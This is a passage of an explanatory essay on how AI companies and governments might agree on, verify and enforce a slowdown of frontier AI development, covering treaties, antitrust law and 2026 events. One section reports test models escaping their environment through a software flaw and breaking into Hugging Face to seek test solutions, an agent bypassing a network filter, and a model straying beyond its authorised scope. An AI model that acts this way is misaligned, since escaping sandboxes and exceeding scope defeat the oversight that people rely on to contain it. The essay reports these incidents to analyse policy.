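Lower limits only delay the problem, so the draft treaty also restricts research into better AI methods. But the same experiment on efficient training might make a chatbot cheaper, help a safety team, or bring superintelligence closer, and inspectors can't tell which the researcher intends. The treaty therefore allows only methods on an approved list in any run above 10²² operations, and presumes that unauthorised development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence. These rules are easier to enforce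 than ones that depend on proving motive, but they would also delay safety methods that nobody has approved yet.

Small experiments and work on paper leave few traces in a data centre, so inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services to detect them. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Many of those people would object to foreign governments tracking them.

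AI that does research makes a slowdown harder to check. The draft treaty mainly restricts training and lets people keep using existing models, but Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that models able to automate much of AI research would also require controls on use, which would be more invasive. If Amodei is right about what has happened since, limits on training alone may already be too weak.

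Another objection is that such a treaty could enable authoritarian government, since it centralises chips and monitors scientists. Scher and colleagues admit the danger but consider the present course worse, because superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of it. Only someone who thinks superintelligence is likely soon would find this persuasive. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification can concentrate power and hinder innovation, and they limit their plans to activities that use thousands of chips for several months. That limit spares small laboratories but would miss many of the runs that the draft treaty bans.

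### What happens after a breach

The simplest response to a breach is to start racing again. A rival can do this without anybody's permission, but doing so ends the slowdown for everyone. A fine is more precise, but it requires an authority over both parties. It therefore suits companies in one country better than rival states.

Other countries could cut off a cheater's chip supply, but the chips it already has would keep working for a few years. A country that expelled its inspectors and still had 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about four months. The draft treaty describes future chips that its governing council could switch off remotely, but these would need security features that today's chips lack.

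That council would initially consist of the United States and China, decide by consensus, and approve surprise inspections. If the consensus rule covered inspections of a member's own sites, that member could block them. Refusal would at least be a warning, and Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a lack of cooperation as a sign of guilt.

A state could also threaten to sabotage a rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They expect countermeasures to start with espionage and covert sabotage, and say they might end with attacks on data centres. The threat doesn't depend on a treaty, so it could also deter a country that never signed one or withdrew. The MIRI team's treaty keeps a similar option open, and the team notes that chips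 are easier to disable when they are in a few known places.

A strike on a data centre risks escalation, because the victim may not know whether a wider attack will follow and may retaliate before finding out. Fear of sabotage also gives states a reason to hide and scatter their chips, which makes verification harder.

If breaches are rare, most alarms are likely to be false, even when inspectors catch most breaches. Suppose a rival cheats in 2 percent of the periods that inspectors examine. The inspectors detect 90 percent of breaches, but also raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the periods without one. Only 27 percent of their alarms would be genuine. Such an alarm justifies a closer inspection or a brief suspension of the slowdown, but if a state answered every alarm with sabotage, nearly three in four of its attacks would hit a rival that had not cheated.

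### How much trust checking can replace

The earlier prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 4 each for mutual restraint, 2 each for mutual racing, and 5 and 0 if only one developer raced. Now let d be the probability that the honest developer learns of a breach and responds in time, so that both end up with 2. Cheating against an honest rival is then worth 5 − 3d, which is less than 4 if d is above one third. Above that point there is a trust threshold, which the earlier formula puts at

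2(1 − d)/(1 + d).

For d to be high, three things have to go right. Inspectors must notice the breach, they must report it honestly and without obstruction, and the honest developer must respond in time. If these are independent and equally likely, the threshold changes as follows:

| Chance that each step works | d | Trust a developer still needs in its rival |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 98% |
| 80% | 51% | 65% |
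| 90% | 73% | 31% |
| 95% | 86% | 15% |

Good checks can replace most of the trust developers would otherwise need in each other, but only if they trust the inspectors and the response to a breach instead. That may be easier, because developers can help choose the inspectors and agree on the response in advance. But excellent inspectors can't make up for a slow response. If inspectors caught and reported every breach, but the honest developer could respond in time only 30 percent of the time, the other developer would still gain by cheating, and no amount of trust would be enough.

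## What happened when the leading companies tried to slow down together in 2026?

In 2026 the heads of most of the leading American AI companies said publicly that AI should advance more slowly. Several of these companies paused part of their work for weeks at a time. But by early December no two of them had announced an agreement on how fast to go, and American competition law gave them a good reason not to make one.

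### Promises with conditions

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in the version that took effect on February 24, 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

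The leader in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model behaves similarly, because it can take precautions only as far as its lead allows. But if Amodei is right about how close the leading American companies are, Anthropic will seldom have a lead that obliges it to stop for long. Rivals would also struggle to tell whether Anthropic had broken the new promise, because they would have to know how far ahead it was, and a company's best model may be one that nobody outside has seen.

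In June, Anthropic set a different condition. Fortune (2026) reported that the company supported a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop on the same terms. A rival that was level with Anthropic and willing to stop would help to meet this condition, but the February policy would still let Anthropic continue because it would have no lead.

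A company can make such an offer without expecting to slow down if it thinks somebody will refuse, and techtrenches.dev dismissed Anthropic's offer as a pledge the company would never have to keep. OpenAI instead wanted democratic governments to set the rules and argued that month that no single company should decide the pace, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Neither position required anybody to slow down in June.

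### What the July statement asked for

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need. They did not ask anyone to slow down either. They worried that the companies were close to automating AI research and might soon want more time, but had no way to slow down together.

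The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, OpenAI's chief research officer and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Their seniority makes the statement hard to dismiss as a protest by junior staff, though a chief scientist's signature doesn't commit a company to anything.

The signatories disagreed about what they were signing. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

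John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave the reason closest to the theory of trust. He thought the statement would help create common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows coordination may be needed and knows that everybody else knows it too. A developer that doesn't know what its rival believes will race in many situations where both would rather hold back. A public list of senior people from competing companies makes such ignorance less likely. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

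### Pauses after security failures

The first companies to stop anything did so because their own systems had misbehaved. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models when they found an unknown flaw in a piece of its software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They had apparently concluded that the company might hold solutions to the test, as The Decoder explains. Several pauses followed over the next months:

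| Company and month | What it paused | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its newest models for deployment | Two weeks | It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3 |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations and its riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | It released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until it has confidence in new safeguards | It shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
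| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller experiments continued |

Axios reported the two-week pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days after restarting that run, it began releasing Astra, its new flagship model. Anthropic described its summer measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

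Reports differ on what led to OpenAI's September pause. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) linked it to an agent that bypassed a network filter on September 20 and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI gave a condition for resuming, but no date. A few days later, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

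Both companies paused valuable work without any promise from a competitor, which disproves the simplest version of the claim that no developer slows down alone. But the claim was always more plausible for long slowdowns than for short ones. A company with a three-month lead loses about 15 percent of it in a two-week pause and nearly half in a six-week pause.

The companies also had self-interested reasons to stop after the incidents. A developer whose agents attack strangers can expect lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers, whatever its rivals are doing. So the summer pauses are weak evidence of what either company would do if its own systems seemed to be behaving well and outside researchers wanted another six months to study them.

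Anthropic's summer pause came at about the same time as OpenAI's, but both companies had had incidents of their own, so the dates don't show that one company's restraint spread to the other. Amodei did argue afterwards that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

### Nine hours in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of agents could do together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar flaws could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

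Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to accept regardless of what its competitors did. The remaining steps depend on others' agreement. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted companies to work on voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take time to pass.

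Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) correctly criticizes the plan because the one thing Anthropic promised to do alone was to let others watch it, which isn't slowing down. But evaluators can still help prepare for a later promise about pace.

Leaders at three other companies replied the same day, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Ninety minutes later, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening, Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the direction and said the details needed working through.

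Altman went furthest. According to the Los Angeles Times, he promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators and wrote that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be" because safety measures have significant costs. He did not say how much slower progress should be.

Musk later described a different version of pacing, saying that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would protect the public from some misuse, but it would also lengthen the deployment lag, which makes a real slowdown harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

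Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join in. Three days after the essay, he implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Delays like this would be enough if every company dared to delay its dangerous models while its competitors went ahead.

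By early December the record of the five companies looked like this:

| Company | What its leader said about pace | What it promised | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Slow down | Embedded evaluators, and a 14-day wait before using new frontier models for capability research | Delayed pretraining, brought in evaluators, released several models |
| OpenAI | Slow down | Embedded evaluators | Paused training, shelved a model, began four evaluator pilots |
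| Google | The direction is right | No known pledge beyond the White House accord | Released four Gemini 4 models |
| SpaceXAI | Slow down, though research probably won't | No known pledge beyond the White House accord | No known slowdown |
| Meta | No general slowdown needed | No known pledge beyond the White House accord | Delayed one model |

The only promise in the table that includes a number is Anthropic's, which specifies 14 days. A competitor would have to find out exactly what Google or SpaceXAI had promised before it could check whether that company was keeping its promise.

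David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, people would know they only wanted rules that favoured them. This reasoning holds only if a company that sincerely wants a joint slowdown would also slow down alone, which is not true in an assurance game. The challenge is still a fair test of whether a company will give up anything for the sake of caution.

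### Did development slow down?

The models released after September 12 show no sign of a slowdown. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile commentary on Amodei's proposals, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Artificial Analysis, which scores models on a common set of tests, gave the best models 53 points on September 7 and gave 58 points to Opus 5.5 by the end of that month.

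However, release dates are a poor measure of how fast companies were working that autumn. Developers spend months training and testing a model, so Opus 5.5 must have been almost finished when Amodei published his essay. If companies did train more slowly from September on, the effect should appear in the models of 2027. *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the longer Chinese version of a UA.News article on the two companies' proposals, reports Yahoo Finance's suggestion that the consequences may show in the second half of that year if Anthropic extends its delay past January.

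A slowdown could still be hard to measure. A delay at Anthropic might not show up in the best available scores if Google kept going. Analysts would also need to know how fast Anthropic would have gone without the delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date for pretraining, as techtrenches.dev complains, and outsiders may not learn when it starts.

The pretraining delay is still the strongest evidence from 2026 that a developer will slow down alone. Amodei says no security or safety incident caused it, and Anthropic will extend it if the improvements aren't good enough by January. The company has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). In the terms of Fudenberg and Koh's model, it is trying to speed up safety progress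 as well as slow itself down.

Self-interest also explains some of this. The delay is partly meant to protect the model's weights from theft, and Anthropic would lose more than anyone if a thief copied a model that was so expensive to train. Anthropic has also delayed the general release of some newer models until it can better detect misuse, which limits its liability. A purely commercial company might have done part of this anyway, but it probably wouldn't have waited six weeks in the middle of a race.

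A few hours after Amodei announced the delay on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. They want to cap how far AI may surpass people and raise the cap as safety methods improve. Before moving up a level, a company would have to prove that it had reliable protection against that level's risks, starting by showing that people can monitor and understand what the model is doing.

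Amodei's proposals for legislation, published the same day, come close to this. He would rather set safety standards for each level of capability than cap computing power, and he would let the authorities block training or deployment that doesn't meet those standards. Both proposals are attempts to turn Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold, which nobody can measure directly, into a test that a company passes or fails.

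Amodei and OpenAI differ on who would do the evaluating. Amodei asks Congress for a government agency, licensed auditors and the power to prohibit a model. According to UA.News, OpenAI did not specify what the government should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It did suggest a measure, perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But laboratories calculate perplexity differently, as OpenAI's chief scientist admitted, so regulators can't yet use it to tell whether two companies are under the same ceiling.

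### Why an agreement to slow down could be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat certain agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A company can legally decide on its own to slow down, but it risks breaking the law if it agrees with a rival to do so.

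An agreement on pace can look much like a limit on output. Suppose two companies each release a better model every six months because each fears losing customers to the other. If they agree to release one a year instead, neither loses customers and both save the cost of a training run. Their subscribers pay the same monthly fee but wait twice as long for improvements.

In both games described at the start, the players prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, as do the members of a cartel. Competition law exists to stop companies from agreeing to such restraint, because their customers normally benefit when they race. The argument for an exception is that racing to build AGI endangers everyone, including people who aren't customers.

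American courts may not accept this argument. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that competitors can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Safety standards as such are lawful, but a pact whose whole purpose is to make rivals compete less is much harder to defend.

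On September 18, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed, mostly on September 12, to slow development, which reduced the value of paid subscriptions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

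The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow down for safety, but they call Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own responsibility with collective restraint, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports. They also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

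The subscribers could have difficulty proving their case. Three executives can praise an essay on the day it appears without having agreed to anything. The subscribers would also have to show what they lost, which is hard while the companies keep releasing better models.

But the lawsuit shows that competitors' efforts to build trust can be used against them in court. The plaintiffs trace the alleged agreement to the July statement. To persuade a rival that it will hold back, a company has to make its intention clear and hear something similar in return, and the clearer this exchange is, the stronger it is as evidence of an agreement.

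### A waiver, an exemption or some advice

Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem in his September essay, where he asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not have to wait for an exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

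Amodei and OpenAI can both be right, because they may have different conversations in mind. Companies might share safety knowledge, such as how to stop agents from escaping. American authorities have said in the past that competitors may exchange information about cybersecurity. But if companies agree on how many months to wait before their next training run, they are limiting what they will sell. OpenAI apparently had doubts about this second kind of conversation too, since UA.News reports that it asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

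Some senators had meanwhile tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). By October 7, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which went well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. The Trump administration responded that the companies were digging a moat, meaning a barrier to keep competitors out (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

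The administration had shown its suspicion earlier. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law. Three days after Amodei's essay, he said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, though he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Officials who think the danger is imaginary will naturally see an exemption as a favor to the companies.

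In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether competitors need special protection to slow down for safety. Most of the experts in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies instead. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the developers had already shown that they lack the right incentives, and preferred to regulate them in advance.

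The experts who want guidance suggested business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. But one expert, citing the engineers' case, doubted that agencies are allowed to weigh safety against competition. A letter also wouldn't stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing. A letter would probably be enough to let companies discuss safety methods, but few general counsels would find one reassuring if the companies agreed to halve the speed of training.

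A law that sets the pace for everyone would avoid the difficulty, because companies would be obeying Congress and wouldn't have to agree with their rivals. This may be partly why Amodei's second essay focuses on legislation, including the mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days.

### Would a slower pace protect the leading companies?

Many critics think pacing mainly benefits the companies that propose it. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful laboratories from one country would set the limits for a technology that affects everyone. Sacks had accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. From a different political direction, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

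Whether they are right depends on the form of the slowdown. A leader might, for example, be three months ahead of one rival and a year ahead of a small newcomer.

- If the leader stops at a fixed ceiling and the others continue, the first rival draws level in three months and the newcomer in a year. This is terrible for the leader.
- If everyone has to work at half speed, the newcomer needs two years to reach the leader's present position. The leader keeps its advantage for longer and spends less.
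- If everyone has to pay 20 million dollars for an audit, Anthropic will hardly notice. The newcomer might go bankrupt.

Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, which should spare most newcomers. But he would let a regulator decide which companies those are, and the companies with the best lobbyists would influence that decision. The charge applies less to his compulsory wait than to the audits, because the wait falls on whichever company makes a large advance and gives the others time to catch up.

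The leading companies could also profit from slowing down even if no competitor disappeared. Each new generation of models costs more than the last, and Reed Albergotti of Semafor argues that investors would see a clearer path to profit if laboratories stopped spending billions on an endless race. This financial incentive makes it easier to believe that the companies will keep an agreement, but it also raises doubts that they want one only for safety.

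The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is regulatory capture. He argues that capture usually happens slowly and in private, and that businesses lose influence over an issue as it becomes politically prominent. People are debating AI regulation publicly, and most of the public is wary of the industry. His argument is more reassuring about a bill that voters follow closely than about technical thresholds that an agency sets two years later. An episode in October could support either side. Critics seized on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and one of its main lobbyists publicly promised to revise it.

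Opponents of a slowdown also have interests at stake. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects the idea that the industry should slow down, and his company would sell fewer chips if it did. Who benefits from a proposal is a good reason to examine it closely, but it doesn't show how dangerous the technology is. The plaintiffs in the September lawsuit strongly dislike the companies' plan, and they too think that development is going too fast.

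### The White House accord and its deadlines

The government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for all AI.) According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for getting problems fixed.

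The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Zuckerberg, who two weeks earlier had seen no need for a general slowdown, praised the accord as a significant step.

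On December 3, officials and company representatives met again and set some dates, CNA reported:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls to stop models from entering systems unexpectedly |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
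| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Neither the accord nor the deadlines set a limit on pace. A company could hire its auditor, write its standards, convene its board committee and still train the next model as fast as its chips allowed. The controls might delay it occasionally, for example if the auditor found a fault that the company had to repair before continuing. But the company could hire more people to get through the controls faster, and then the controls would cause no delay.

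The accord does little for trust between competitors either. Auditors report to the board of the company they audit, so OpenAI would not learn from them whether Google was racing. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety, which gives rivals an official occasion to talk. But the accord doesn't change competition law, so a company that proposed a timetable for slower training at one of these meetings would be taking a legal risk.

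The companies have at least made promises with deadlines that outsiders can check. By the end of January it should be clear whether each has an auditor and a set of minimum standards. A federal task force announced on October 4 must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its report is therefore due around February 1, 2027, the day after the companies' last deadline.

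## Can rival governments agree on a pace?

Congress could order every American developer to slow down, but the order would not apply in China. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone would mostly hand leadership to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. The same reasoning applies to countries whose developers are only months apart. If American companies agreed on a pace, they would still have to worry about Chinese companies, and only the two governments could resolve that concern.

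Each government can cite the other as a reason not to slow down. An American official who opposes a slowdown can point to Alibaba's roadmap towards superintelligence. A Chinese official can quote President Trump, who said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" (*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, The New Indian Express).

### How close China is, and what it wants

Some people who bring up China are making a factual claim that its developers are close behind and would keep going if others slowed down. Others cite China as a reason to reject any restraint, whatever its developers are doing.

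The factual claim has considerable support. In January, Amodei called China second only to the United States in AI capabilities and the country most likely to overtake it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In September, commentators on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed whether China would slow down too and described the Chinese developers Zhipu and Moonshot as "turning the crank".

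Evidence about China's intentions is weaker. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They do not yet see secrecy and technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the US have constructed almost all of the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies.

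Beijing's saying little in public can't rule out a Chinese race, because a government racing in secret would do the same. The length of a safe American pause depends on Chinese developers' speed rather than their motives, since a company that follows the leader for profit catches up as quickly as one under orders to win. Beijing's intentions matter more for whether it would sign an agreement and keep it.

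Governments have misjudged a rival's progress before. In the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence put the Soviet total at 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had.

American policy doesn't fully match the claim that everything depends on beating China. The New Indian Express quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. Yet his government has licensed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip. A government that feared a Chinese lead above all else would be unlikely to risk such sales, even if, as officials might argue, they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

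Beijing's statements favour safety and cooperation, but not a slower pace. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for testing based on risk and for AI that stays under human control. It also affirms every country's equal right to develop AI, and opposes technological monopolies and export barriers. On September 28, 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have a central role, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

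The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, was much harsher about Amodei's essay. Alberto quotes it in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as calling the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude China from global governance. Amodei's language may have made this response more likely. Falcucci objects in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* that a country is unlikely to negotiate after being called a "grave danger". Falcucci would rather start from what both countries stand to lose.

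The US government rejects the forum that China prefers. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). That leaves direct talks, which both governments say they want.

### Four levels of agreement

Amodei's September essay describes four agreements that the United States and its adversaries might reach. The Los Angeles Times lists them from most to least feasible. The second and third columns below follow from what each agreement would require.

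| Agreement | What each country would have to check | What a cheater would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | That the other's government and developers block these uses | A weapon that might also kill its own people |
| Test models before release for cyber and biological risks | That the tests are sound and cover the models in use | An earlier release |
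| Set a speed limit on AI that improves itself | How much AI contributes to AI research | A lead that compounds |
| Pace or pause all frontier development | Every large training run, and some research | Possibly the whole race |

A ban on narrow uses of AI, such as helping to build biological weapons, requires little trust because a terrorist with such a weapon would threaten both the United States and China. Testers can also ask a released model for forbidden help and see whether it refuses. But users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. A strict ban could therefore require Chinese developers to stop publishing their strongest models, which would hurt them more than it would hurt American companies that keep their weights private.

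States themselves are harder to check. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it.

**Testing before release** requires each country to believe the other's results. Amodei suggests that a global standards body might do the testing. But good tests for biological and cyber risks reveal what a government's experts know about weapons, so neither side will want to share all of them. The agreement restricts releases but not training, so a country gains fairly little by cheating, and both countries could comply fully and still develop AI as fast as before.

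**A speed limit** is the lowest level that would directly slow development. Amodei argues that a country gives up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". This is true if both countries comply. Suppose two equal countries could each double their research capability every four months, and the limit allows a doubling every eight. A country that secretly ignores the limit is 19 percent ahead after two months, 2.8 times as capable after a year, and eight times as capable after two years. So a country that complies gives up little if inspectors catch breaches within months.

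Amodei compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one answering users' questions. The methods described earlier for checking computing work could make the limit easier to verify, but they require access that neither government has offered.

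**A full pause** would demand the most from both countries, but it would be simpler to check than a speed limit because any large training run would be a breach. Inspectors wouldn't have to work out how fast AI is improving itself, though they would still have to find hidden runs. If China were nine months behind and secretly continued at half speed while the United States stopped, it would draw level after 18 months. If the United States cheated in the same way over the same period, it would double its lead.

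Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the research firm Gladstone AI, says in Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that nobody yet has the technology to verify a Chinese halt with confidence. He also considers a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to approve it. But Congress can instead approve an international agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did with the 1972 interim agreement on missile launchers.

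### Would China agree to stay second?

An equal slowdown preserves the ranking between countries, as it does between companies, so China would stay behind for as long as the deal lasted. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get China to agree to a mutual deal.

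Threats might get a country to sign, but one that signs under pressure has more reason to cheat, so the deal would need stricter inspections. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the shared slowdown begins only once the follower has caught up, a condition few American politicians would defend.

Amodei wants to seek coordination with China while keeping export controls on chips. The New Indian Express says it is contradictory to ask the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It says he is assuming the "Subversion" case from Roussel and colleagues' model, in which the country behind races whenever the leader holds back. According to the newspaper, that case ends when the country behind comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. The newspaper's claim is slightly too strong, because a promise to share the benefits of winning can also end the case in the same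 model, though neither remedy is a chip ban.

Export controls can still be useful as insurance in case the talks fail, but Chinese officials have no way to tell whether the controls are insurance or an attempt to win the race.

### What the two governments agreed in autumn 2026

The September agreement grew out of economic talks. American and Chinese officials discussed AI on the weekend before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

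After the summit, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would qualify for the channel or what the countries would tell each other. Bessent said later talks could cover protocols for threats such as uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

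Bessent gave a fuller account in a speech in New York in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported that he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* adds that he recognized the two countries were competing and didn't expect their interests always to align.

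Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, reporting that Xi had told Trump the countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

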